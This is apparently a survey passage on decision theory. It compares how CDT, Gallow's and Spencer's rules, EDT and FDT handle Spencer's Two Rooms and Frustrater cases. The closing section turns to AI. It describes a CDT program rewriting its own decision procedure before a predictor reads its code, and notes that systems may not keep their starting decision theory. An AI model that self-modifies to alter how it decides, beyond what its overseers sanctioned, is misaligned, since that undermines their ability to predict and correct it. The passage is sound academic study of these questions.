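Solomon says that Two Rooms is then no further threat, because the causalist expects to get $40 in Room #2. That does not follow for the agent who deliberates in this way. If her credences about her own choice are accurate, she has about a 15% chance of taking a box, and people who take a box average only $7.50. Without risk weighting, Room #2 is worth about 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 7.5, or $35.20 with unrounded figures, which is barely more than the $35 in Room #1. But she is risk-averse, and she has only about an 87% chance of getting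 $40 or more. With r(p) = p², Room #2 is worth about $30 to her, so she takes the $35 and violates the Guaranteed Principle.

She can't solve this by resolving to take the envelope whenever she is indifferent. If she knew she would take it, the boxes would look better again and she would no longer be indifferent.

A more risk-averse agent can do better. With r(p) = p⁵, a box is worth about $38.70 to someone who is sure she will take the envelope. She can therefore settle on taking the envelope, which makes Room #2 worth $40 to her. But this agent is extremely cautious, since she would value an even chance of $100 at about $3. The more reliable the Frustrater is, the more risk-averse she has to be. If he is right 99% of the time, the exponent has to be about 45, and she would value a 90% chance of $100 at less than a dollar. If he is always right, someone sure of taking the envelope is also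 sure that each box holds $50, so there is no risk to avoid. The intuition in favour of the envelope does not weaken as the Frustrater becomes more reliable, which counts against the idea that it comes from risk aversion.

Solomon answers part of this by arguing that a causalist should not expect the envelope to be best in every state of mind. The only argument for expecting that, he says, is that people who take boxes usually get nothing, and causalists already reject such evidential reasoning. This may be a fair reply to someone who insists on the envelope in The Frustrater, but it does not help in Two Rooms, where Spencer relies on a principle about guaranteed sums.

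Solomon adds that causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can dismiss the preference for the envelope as the same mistake that people make in Allais's lotteries. But he concedes that this does not obviously explain away the intuition against Room #1. The agent there turns down a room with a certain $40 in it for a certain $35, so the judgement that she has made a mistake doesn't seem to depend on risk aversion. He suggests that these causalists look to Rothfus's theory, or treat Two Rooms as another case in which CDT gives inconsistent advice over time.

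Risk aversion also doesn't help with Ahmed's case of the man who can let a coin choose his city. Joyce treats that case as equivalent to The Frustrater, but Solomon points out that the coin is no safer than either city, so a risk-averse causalist is as indifferent between the options as any other causalist. Solomon thinks this supports his diagnosis, since risk aversion should not explain cases in which no option is safe.

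### Doing without precise credences

Calculating U-values requires precise credences, and Rhys Borchert argued in 2023 that the agent in The Frustrater should not have precise ones about what the boxes contain. Evidence can support a precise conditional credence without supporting a precise unconditional one. In an example Borchert borrows from Scott Sturgeon, a container is full of coloured balls, some with red spots. Exactly three balls are blue, and one of those has a spot. The probability that a drawn ball has a spot, given that it is blue, is one third, but the example doesn't fix the unconditional probability that it has a spot.

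Borchert thinks the Frustrater's record is similar. It supports a credence that A is empty given that the agent takes A, but no particular unconditional credence that A is empty. Without an unconditional credence, the boxes have no U-values, and CDT neither recommends nor forbids the envelope.

An obvious objection is that CDT must still forbid the envelope, because at least one box beats it whatever credences she adopts. Borchert replies that this reverses the order of "every" and "some". Suppose someone can have $40, a ticket that pays $41 if a coin lands heads, or a ticket that pays $41 if it lands tails. However the coin lands, some ticket beats the $40, but neither ticket beats it on both outcomes, and it would be foolish to give up the $40. Similarly, no single box beats the envelope on every set of credences.

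But CDT then gives no advice in Newcomb's problem either. Borchert suggests adding a rule that forbids an option if some other option has a higher U-value on every coherent set of credences. The rule restores the advice to take both boxes, but gives none in The Frustrater.

Borchert addresses the original case. Whether his proposal helps in Two Rooms depends on what rule the agent follows when her credences are imprecise. On a rule from Isaac Levi, an option is permissible if it maximises U-value on at least one of the sets of credences that represent her state of mind. The envelope doesn't maximise U-value on any of them, so she knows that she will take a box in Room #2 and that it will probably be empty. She therefore still prefers Room #1.

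Under another rule, Γ-maximin, she chooses the option whose lowest U-value is highest. If her evidence leaves open, for each box, that it is almost certainly empty, then each box has a lowest U-value near zero, and she takes the envelope. Room #2 is then worth $40, and P2 is false. Borchert acknowledges that this rule has its own drawback, because it seems to endorse refusing new information in some cases.

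Two Rooms raises a further difficulty. If the agent knows that she follows Γ-maximin, she can predict before entering either room that she would take the envelope in Room #2. Given the Frustrater's record, she should be confident that he predicted this and put $50 in each box. If she still believes this when she enters Room #2, each box will look better to her than the envelope.

Borchert would say that the agent should not use this belief when she chooses, because he thinks her confidence about what she will do should not count as a reason for or against doing it. He notes that Joyce disagrees, because for Joyce the reason is where the money probably is, and the agent's prediction of her own choice is only evidence about that. Two Rooms makes Borchert's position harder to defend. The agent has to predict her later choice to value Room #2 at all, and Spencer assumes that she loses no information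 when she enters. To take the envelope, she would have to ignore a belief about the boxes that she had good reason to form before she entered.

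## Theories that take the envelope

A theory that recommends the envelope can give an agent a reason to enter Room #2. Gallow's revised causal theory, a rule of Spencer's own, EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) all recommend the envelope in The Frustrater. They differ on Newcomb's problem, and some violate the Guaranteed Principle in other cases.

### Gallow's rule

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow agrees with other causalists that an agent should not favour an option because choosing it is good news about what the world already contains. But he thinks orthodox CDT is wrong to also ignore news about how much good the option itself would do.

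To compare X with Y, Gallow's agent supposes that she chooses X and asks how much better than Y it would then look. Let U_X(Y) be the U-value that Y would have if she learned that she had chosen X. The score of X against Y is:

I(X, Y) = U_X(X) − U_X(Y)

She works out the score of Y against X in the same way, but supposing that she chooses Y, and prefers the option with the higher score. In the small-sum version of Newcomb's problem, M always holds $10 more than L, so M scores 10 and L scores −10. She therefore takes M, as orthodox causalists do.

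Gallow tests the rule on a variant of The Frustrater with slightly different sums and an 80% reliable predictor, and the rule favours the safe option. It does the same with Spencer's sums. If the predictor is nearly perfect, an agent who takes the envelope gets $40 when each box holds $50. If she takes a box, she gets nothing when she could have had $40 by taking the envelope.

I(envelope, box) = 40 − 50 = −10

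I(box, envelope) = 0 − 40 = −40

Whichever option she chooses, the alternative then looks better, but the difference is smaller if she chooses the envelope. She therefore takes the envelope, so Room #2 is worth $40 to her and she enters it.

The verdict changes if the Frustrater puts more than $80 in each box when he predicts the envelope. Suppose he puts $100 in each instead of $50. The envelope's score falls to 40 − 100 = −60, while a box still scores −40, so the agent takes a box, which is almost certainly empty. She can foresee this, so she values Room #2 at almost nothing and takes the $35 in Room #1. This violates the Guaranteed Principle, because Room #2 still guarantees $40.

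Gallow accepts the same kind of verdict in *Riches and Rationality*, though he does not discuss this version. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, an evidentialist, and Chloe, a causalist. In one of their games, envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take Y, and nothing otherwise. Players who take X average $10, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. Players who take Y get $20, but X holds $90 on average for them, so they forgo $70. Chloe concludes that she must take X because she would forgo less by taking it. By the same reasoning, she would rather be forced to take $15 than play this game, although she could be sure of $20 by taking Y.

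Erica calls this silly, since she leaves with more money. Chloe answers that a rational choice creates wealth, and that inheriting a fortune doesn't make someone a wise investor. Her reply is good in Newcomb's problem but weaker here, because Erica's $20 comes from Y, which holds $20 for Chloe too. The predictor left Erica more money in X, but she doesn't take it.

With three or more options, Gallow's agent compares them in pairs. If the comparisons form a cycle, she keeps the strongest comparisons and drops the weakest. She therefore always chooses an option that beats each of the others in a pair. An agent who follows orthodox CDT may not. Suppose that, in Gallow's variant of The Frustrater, such an agent initially thinks she is equally likely to take any available option. If she is offered only the safe box and one risky box, she values them at $40 and $28. When the other risky box is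 added, she values each risky box at about $47, so the safe box goes from best to worst.

The theory sometimes recommends an option that does worse than a particular alternative no matter what the predictor did. In The Semi-Frustrater, for example, it recommends giving up a small bonus in order to use the hand that the predictor cannot read. Gallow accepts this because the agent would expect some other option to do better whichever option she chose.

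### Spencer's own rule

In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) continues to hold, with Wells, that an agent should maximise U-value whenever some option has the highest U-value and would still have the highest after she chose it. No option in The Frustrater meets this condition.

When every option fails, Spencer's agent makes her dependency hypotheses less detailed. At first, each one specifies the laws of nature and history up to the present. She deletes the most recent stretch of history and recalculates, then deletes more, until some option passes. She still weights each hypothesis by her unconditional credence, but she treats her choice as evidence about everything the hypothesis leaves out. If she deletes everything, she is maximising V-value.

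In The Frustrater, the agent deletes the history back to before the prediction and stops there. The hypotheses then leave open which box is full. Taking a box is evidence that it is empty, so each box is worth almost nothing. The envelope is worth $40, so she takes it. She also takes the envelope if each box would hold $100, so she avoids the violation that Gallow's rule leads to.

Spencer considers a simpler rule that switches straight to V-value whenever U-value fails to guide. He rejects it because of a case he calls The Meta-Frustrater. One of two minions has put $100 in one of two boxes, trying to leave the agent with the empty one. One minion predicts correctly 90% of the time and the other 50%. The agent earns an extra $5 if she points to her box with her right hand. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor assigned her the more accurate minion if he predicted that she would use her right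 hand, and the less accurate one if he predicted that she would use her left.

With a perfect Meta-Frustrater, pointing with the left hand has a V-value of 50 and pointing with the right has a V-value of 15. But each minion reads both hands equally well, so whichever minion the agent faces, the right hand earns $5 more. Spencer thinks she should use the right hand, and his rule gives the same answer because it uses hypotheses that specify which minion she faces but not which box is full. However, if the minions predicted before the Meta-Frustrater did, the rule recommends the left hand. It is hard to see why the order should matter. Spencer is unsure whether the second recommendation is wrong, and suggests that one might choose which facts to delete by how easily they could have been different instead of by their dates.

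He supports the preference for detailed hypotheses with a computer simulation of 15,000 random decisions, each with four options and 16 dependency hypotheses. He scored each rule by the average U-value of the options it selects, setting the score for maximising U-value at 1. Scores fell with each step to less detailed hypotheses, and maximising V-value scored 0.964. An evidentialist would object to scoring the rules by U-value.

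Spencer's rule satisfies his own Guaranteed Principle, at least when entering a room tells the agent nothing about what is inside. Any option the rule recommends must look at least as good as a guaranteed $n once she supposes that she has chosen it, so she values the room at $n or more. This condition holds in Two Rooms, where the Frustrater predicted only what she would do if she entered.

The rule can still violate the principle when entering a room is evidence about what it pays. In the room described earlier, a closed box beside the $40 envelope pays only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would enter. If she is sure that she will take the $35 elsewhere, she values that room at $5. Taking the $35 has the higher U-value and would still have the higher U-value after she chose it, so Spencer's rule recommends it, even though the room guarantees $40.

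Spencer could restrict the principle to decisions that provide no evidence about their contents. His derivation compares decisions that the agent faces with the same credences, so it arguably supports only this narrower principle. The narrower principle still counts against orthodox CDT in Two Rooms, and against Gallow's rule when each box would hold $100.

### Knowingly choosing the best

Spencer also objects that rules like Gallow's can wrongly forbid an agent to choose an option even when she knows that she will choose it and that it is better than every alternative. Gallow sets out and answers this objection in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*.

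Amelia must take one of two envelopes, a or b. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take a, he put $1 in a and nothing in b. If he predicted b, he put $2 in b and nothing in a. Amelia is certain that he predicted correctly, and she knows that she will take a, so she can work out that a holds $1 and b is empty. But a scores 1 on Gallow's rule and b scores 2, so the rule requires her to take b.

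Gallow accepts that his rule breaks the principle, but replies that CDT and Spencer's rule break it too. Suppose Casey faces the same kind of choice between envelopes c and d, except that c would hold $1 and d would hold much more, say $100. Suppose also that he is 99% confident that he will take c, and that this is enough for him to know it. He then knows that c holds $1 and d is empty. But c has a U-value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and d has a U-value of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so CDT requires him to take d. Spencer's rule also requires this, since d would look better still if he chose it.

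One could say that Casey doesn't know what he will choose, perhaps because knowledge requires certainty. Gallow answers that defenders of his rule could say the same about Amelia. Spencer has also suggested that nobody can know that one option is better than another if it has a lower expected value. Gallow objects by analogy that someone can know that Grant is taller than Emilia even if a tiny chance that a growth ray has made her gigantic raises her expected height above his.

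Gallow is right that the principle as stated rules out all three theories. But Casey's case, unlike Amelia's, depends on a small chance of a large prize. A weaker principle would permit an agent to choose the option she knows to be best if it also has the highest expected value by her present credences. CDT satisfies this weaker principle, and so does Spencer's rule in cases like these, but Gallow's rule still violates it in Amelia's case.

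People who take the envelope in The Frustrater have to reject a related principle, which permits an agent to choose an option she knows to be best even if she does not expect to choose it. If an agent knows she will take the envelope and that the Frustrater foresaw this, she knows each box holds $50. If he had added a dollar to box A, she would know A was the best option. According to Gallow, Spencer accepts that there are counterexamples to this principle. A causalist may think the principle is too much to give up, but if the agent took A, she would probably find it empty, because her reason for thinking it held money was that she would not take it.

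### Evidential decision theory

EDT recommends the envelope for a simpler reason, which is that the boxes have low V-values. Even if the Frustrater is right only 90% of the time, his errors are split evenly, and the chosen box holds $100 whenever he is wrong, that box has a V-value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 = 10.

EDT also satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in general. An evidentialist facing a decision that guarantees $n always takes an option with a V-value of at least n, so agreeing to face the decision has a V-value of at least n. This holds even when entering a room is evidence about what it contains. Spencer suggested that people who take one box might reject the principle, but they don't need to.

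Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that CDT can also lead an agent to refuse free money. In *Frustration and Delay*, a scan has predicted, with 99% accuracy, which of two boxes a contestant will end up taking, and the producers have put $1 million in the other. The contestant can take a box at once, or accept $1,000 first and then take a box. Accepting the money changes neither the contents of the boxes nor which one she ends up taking.

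Suppose she thinks each box equally likely to be full. Taking either one immediately has a U-value of $500,000. If she delays, her choice of box becomes a future event, and she expects only a 1% chance of choosing a full box, so delaying has a U-value of 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000. She should therefore refuse the $1,000 according to CDT, but accept it according to EDT, since taking a box immediately has a V-value of only $10,000.

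Joyce defends a causalist who refuses to pay for a coin toss by saying that the coin offers her nothing she does not already have. Ahmed points out that this defense does not help here, because the contestant who delays gets the same gambles later and keeps the $1,000. An agent who follows Gallow's rule also refuses the $1,000, as one who follows CDT does, because taking a box immediately scores −$1,000 against delaying, while delaying scores 11,000 − 500,000 = −$489,000 against taking a box.

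Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an even simpler way to lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. Given her current credences, at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, so buying it seems to earn her at least 50 cents on average. In fact, buyers lose 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). The offer poses the same problem for CDT as The Frustrater, with keeping one's money in place of taking the envelope.

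Evidentialists can lose money too. Frank Arntzenius published a case in 2008 in which the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If he says she will win, EDT favours the Red Sox because she would win $2 instead of $1. If he says she will lose, EDT still favours the Red Sox because she would lose $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist who always bets on the Yankees in the same games gains an average of 70 cents. Ian Wells argued in 2019 that another case also leaves evidentialists poorer than causalists with the same opportunities, but Ahmed disputes this.

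An evidentialist can reply that Mary does better than the causalist whenever both have heard the same prediction. But the bets have no effect on who wins, and Mary keeps betting on a team she knows usually loses. Followers of both theories predictably lose money in some cases, so a loss alone does not show which theory is false. Spencer's argument does not depend on such losses, because he derives the Guaranteed Principle from claims about preference.

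Spencer has a separate argument against EDT. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, start from the principle that an agent may always choose an option if she is certain that it has the highest objective value. They show that EDT violates this principle if options have objective values. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent is certain that taking both boxes would earn her $1,000 more than taking one, but EDT forbids taking both. An evidentialist can respond by denying that options have objective values.

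Spencer may also have trouble keeping the principle. Suppose an agent is certain that she will take the envelope, and that the Frustrater predicted this and added a dollar to A. She is then certain that A is the best option, but Spencer still thinks she must take the envelope.

### Functional decision theory

FDT comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Benjamin Levinstein and Soares defended it to philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

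An agent who follows FDT treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure. Someone who predicts her accurately by modelling her reasoning must, in effect, work out the same procedure's output. So for each option she asks what would happen if the procedure had that output everywhere, including in the predictor's model. Levinstein and Soares apply this to a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing costs $1,000. Death will be waiting in Aleppo if her procedure outputs "flee" and in Damascus if it outputs "stay". She dies either way, so she stays and saves the money.

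The same reasoning leads her to take the envelope in The Frustrater. If her procedure outputs "take A" or "take B", an accurate Frustrater predicted that and left the box empty, so she gets nothing. If it outputs "take the envelope", she gets $40. In Two Rooms, she therefore does better by entering Room #2 and taking the envelope than by taking the $35. Raising the contents of each box to $100 when he predicts the envelope makes no difference, because a procedure that takes a box can't get her that money.

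So far FDT agrees with EDT, including in Newcomb's problem, where both recommend taking one box. The two differ when a choice correlates with something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose the Frustrater bases his prediction on a harmless gene that people who take A usually have, and does not model the agent's reasoning. Changing the output of her procedure would not change her genes, so under FDT she reasons as an orthodox causalist would and takes a box. Spencer does not say how the Frustrater makes his predictions, so FDT recommends the envelope only on an assumption about his method.

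William MacAskill presses this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A predictor might start with a crude statistical correlation and gradually refine it until it amounts to a model of the agent's reasoning. At some point FDT's advice has to change, even though the predictions may be equally reliable throughout. It is also unclear when two physical processes count as running the same procedure.

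Another problem for FDT is that the agent may have to suppose something mathematically impossible. If her procedure is deterministic and outputs "envelope", it can't output "A" given the same input. But to compare the options, she has to suppose that it does and work out what else would be different, which is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general theory of such counterfactuals. In The Frustrater the answer seems clear because the predictor's model is so closely tied to her choice, but in less clear cases FDT doesn't yet give definite advice.

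Even where FDT's advice is definite, some of it is hard to accept. In an example of MacAskill's, an agent must take one of two boxes. She can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, because an agent whose decision procedure outputs "left" almost never faces a bomb and saves $100. But this agent does face a bomb, and following FDT's advice will kill her. A defender of FDT can reply that an agent who follows it would almost never be in this position. That explains why someone might want the disposition in advance, but it gives this agent little reason to act on it once she sees the bomb.

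Schwarz gives another example in his 2018 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children, even though he exists whatever he chooses.

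### Programs that can be copied or predicted

These cases matter more for AI systems than for people, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to find out what it will do. Two copies of one program may also have to interact. In a prisoner's dilemma between them, each copy should defect under orthodox CDT, whatever the other does, but cooperate under FDT, because both copies will produce the same output.

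In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested how language models reason about such situations. Models that did better on questions with uncontroversial answers also tended to favour EDT on questions that divide philosophers.

A program that follows CDT may also have reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it will face Two Rooms tomorrow, and the Frustrater has not yet examined its code. If it stays as it is, it will avoid Room #2 and get $35. If it rewrites itself to take the envelope, the Frustrater will read the new code and the program will get $40, so by CDT's standards the change is worth up to $5. Spencer's agent stays out of Room #2 because of how she would choose there, whereas the program can change how it would choose. For alignment researchers, this means that a system may not keep the decision theory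 it starts with.

Once the Frustrater has examined the code and filled the boxes, CDT no longer favours a rewrite that takes the envelope. By the program's present credences, at least one of the boxes has an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT favours a rewrite that takes that box. But if the Frustrater foresaw the rewrite, that box is empty.
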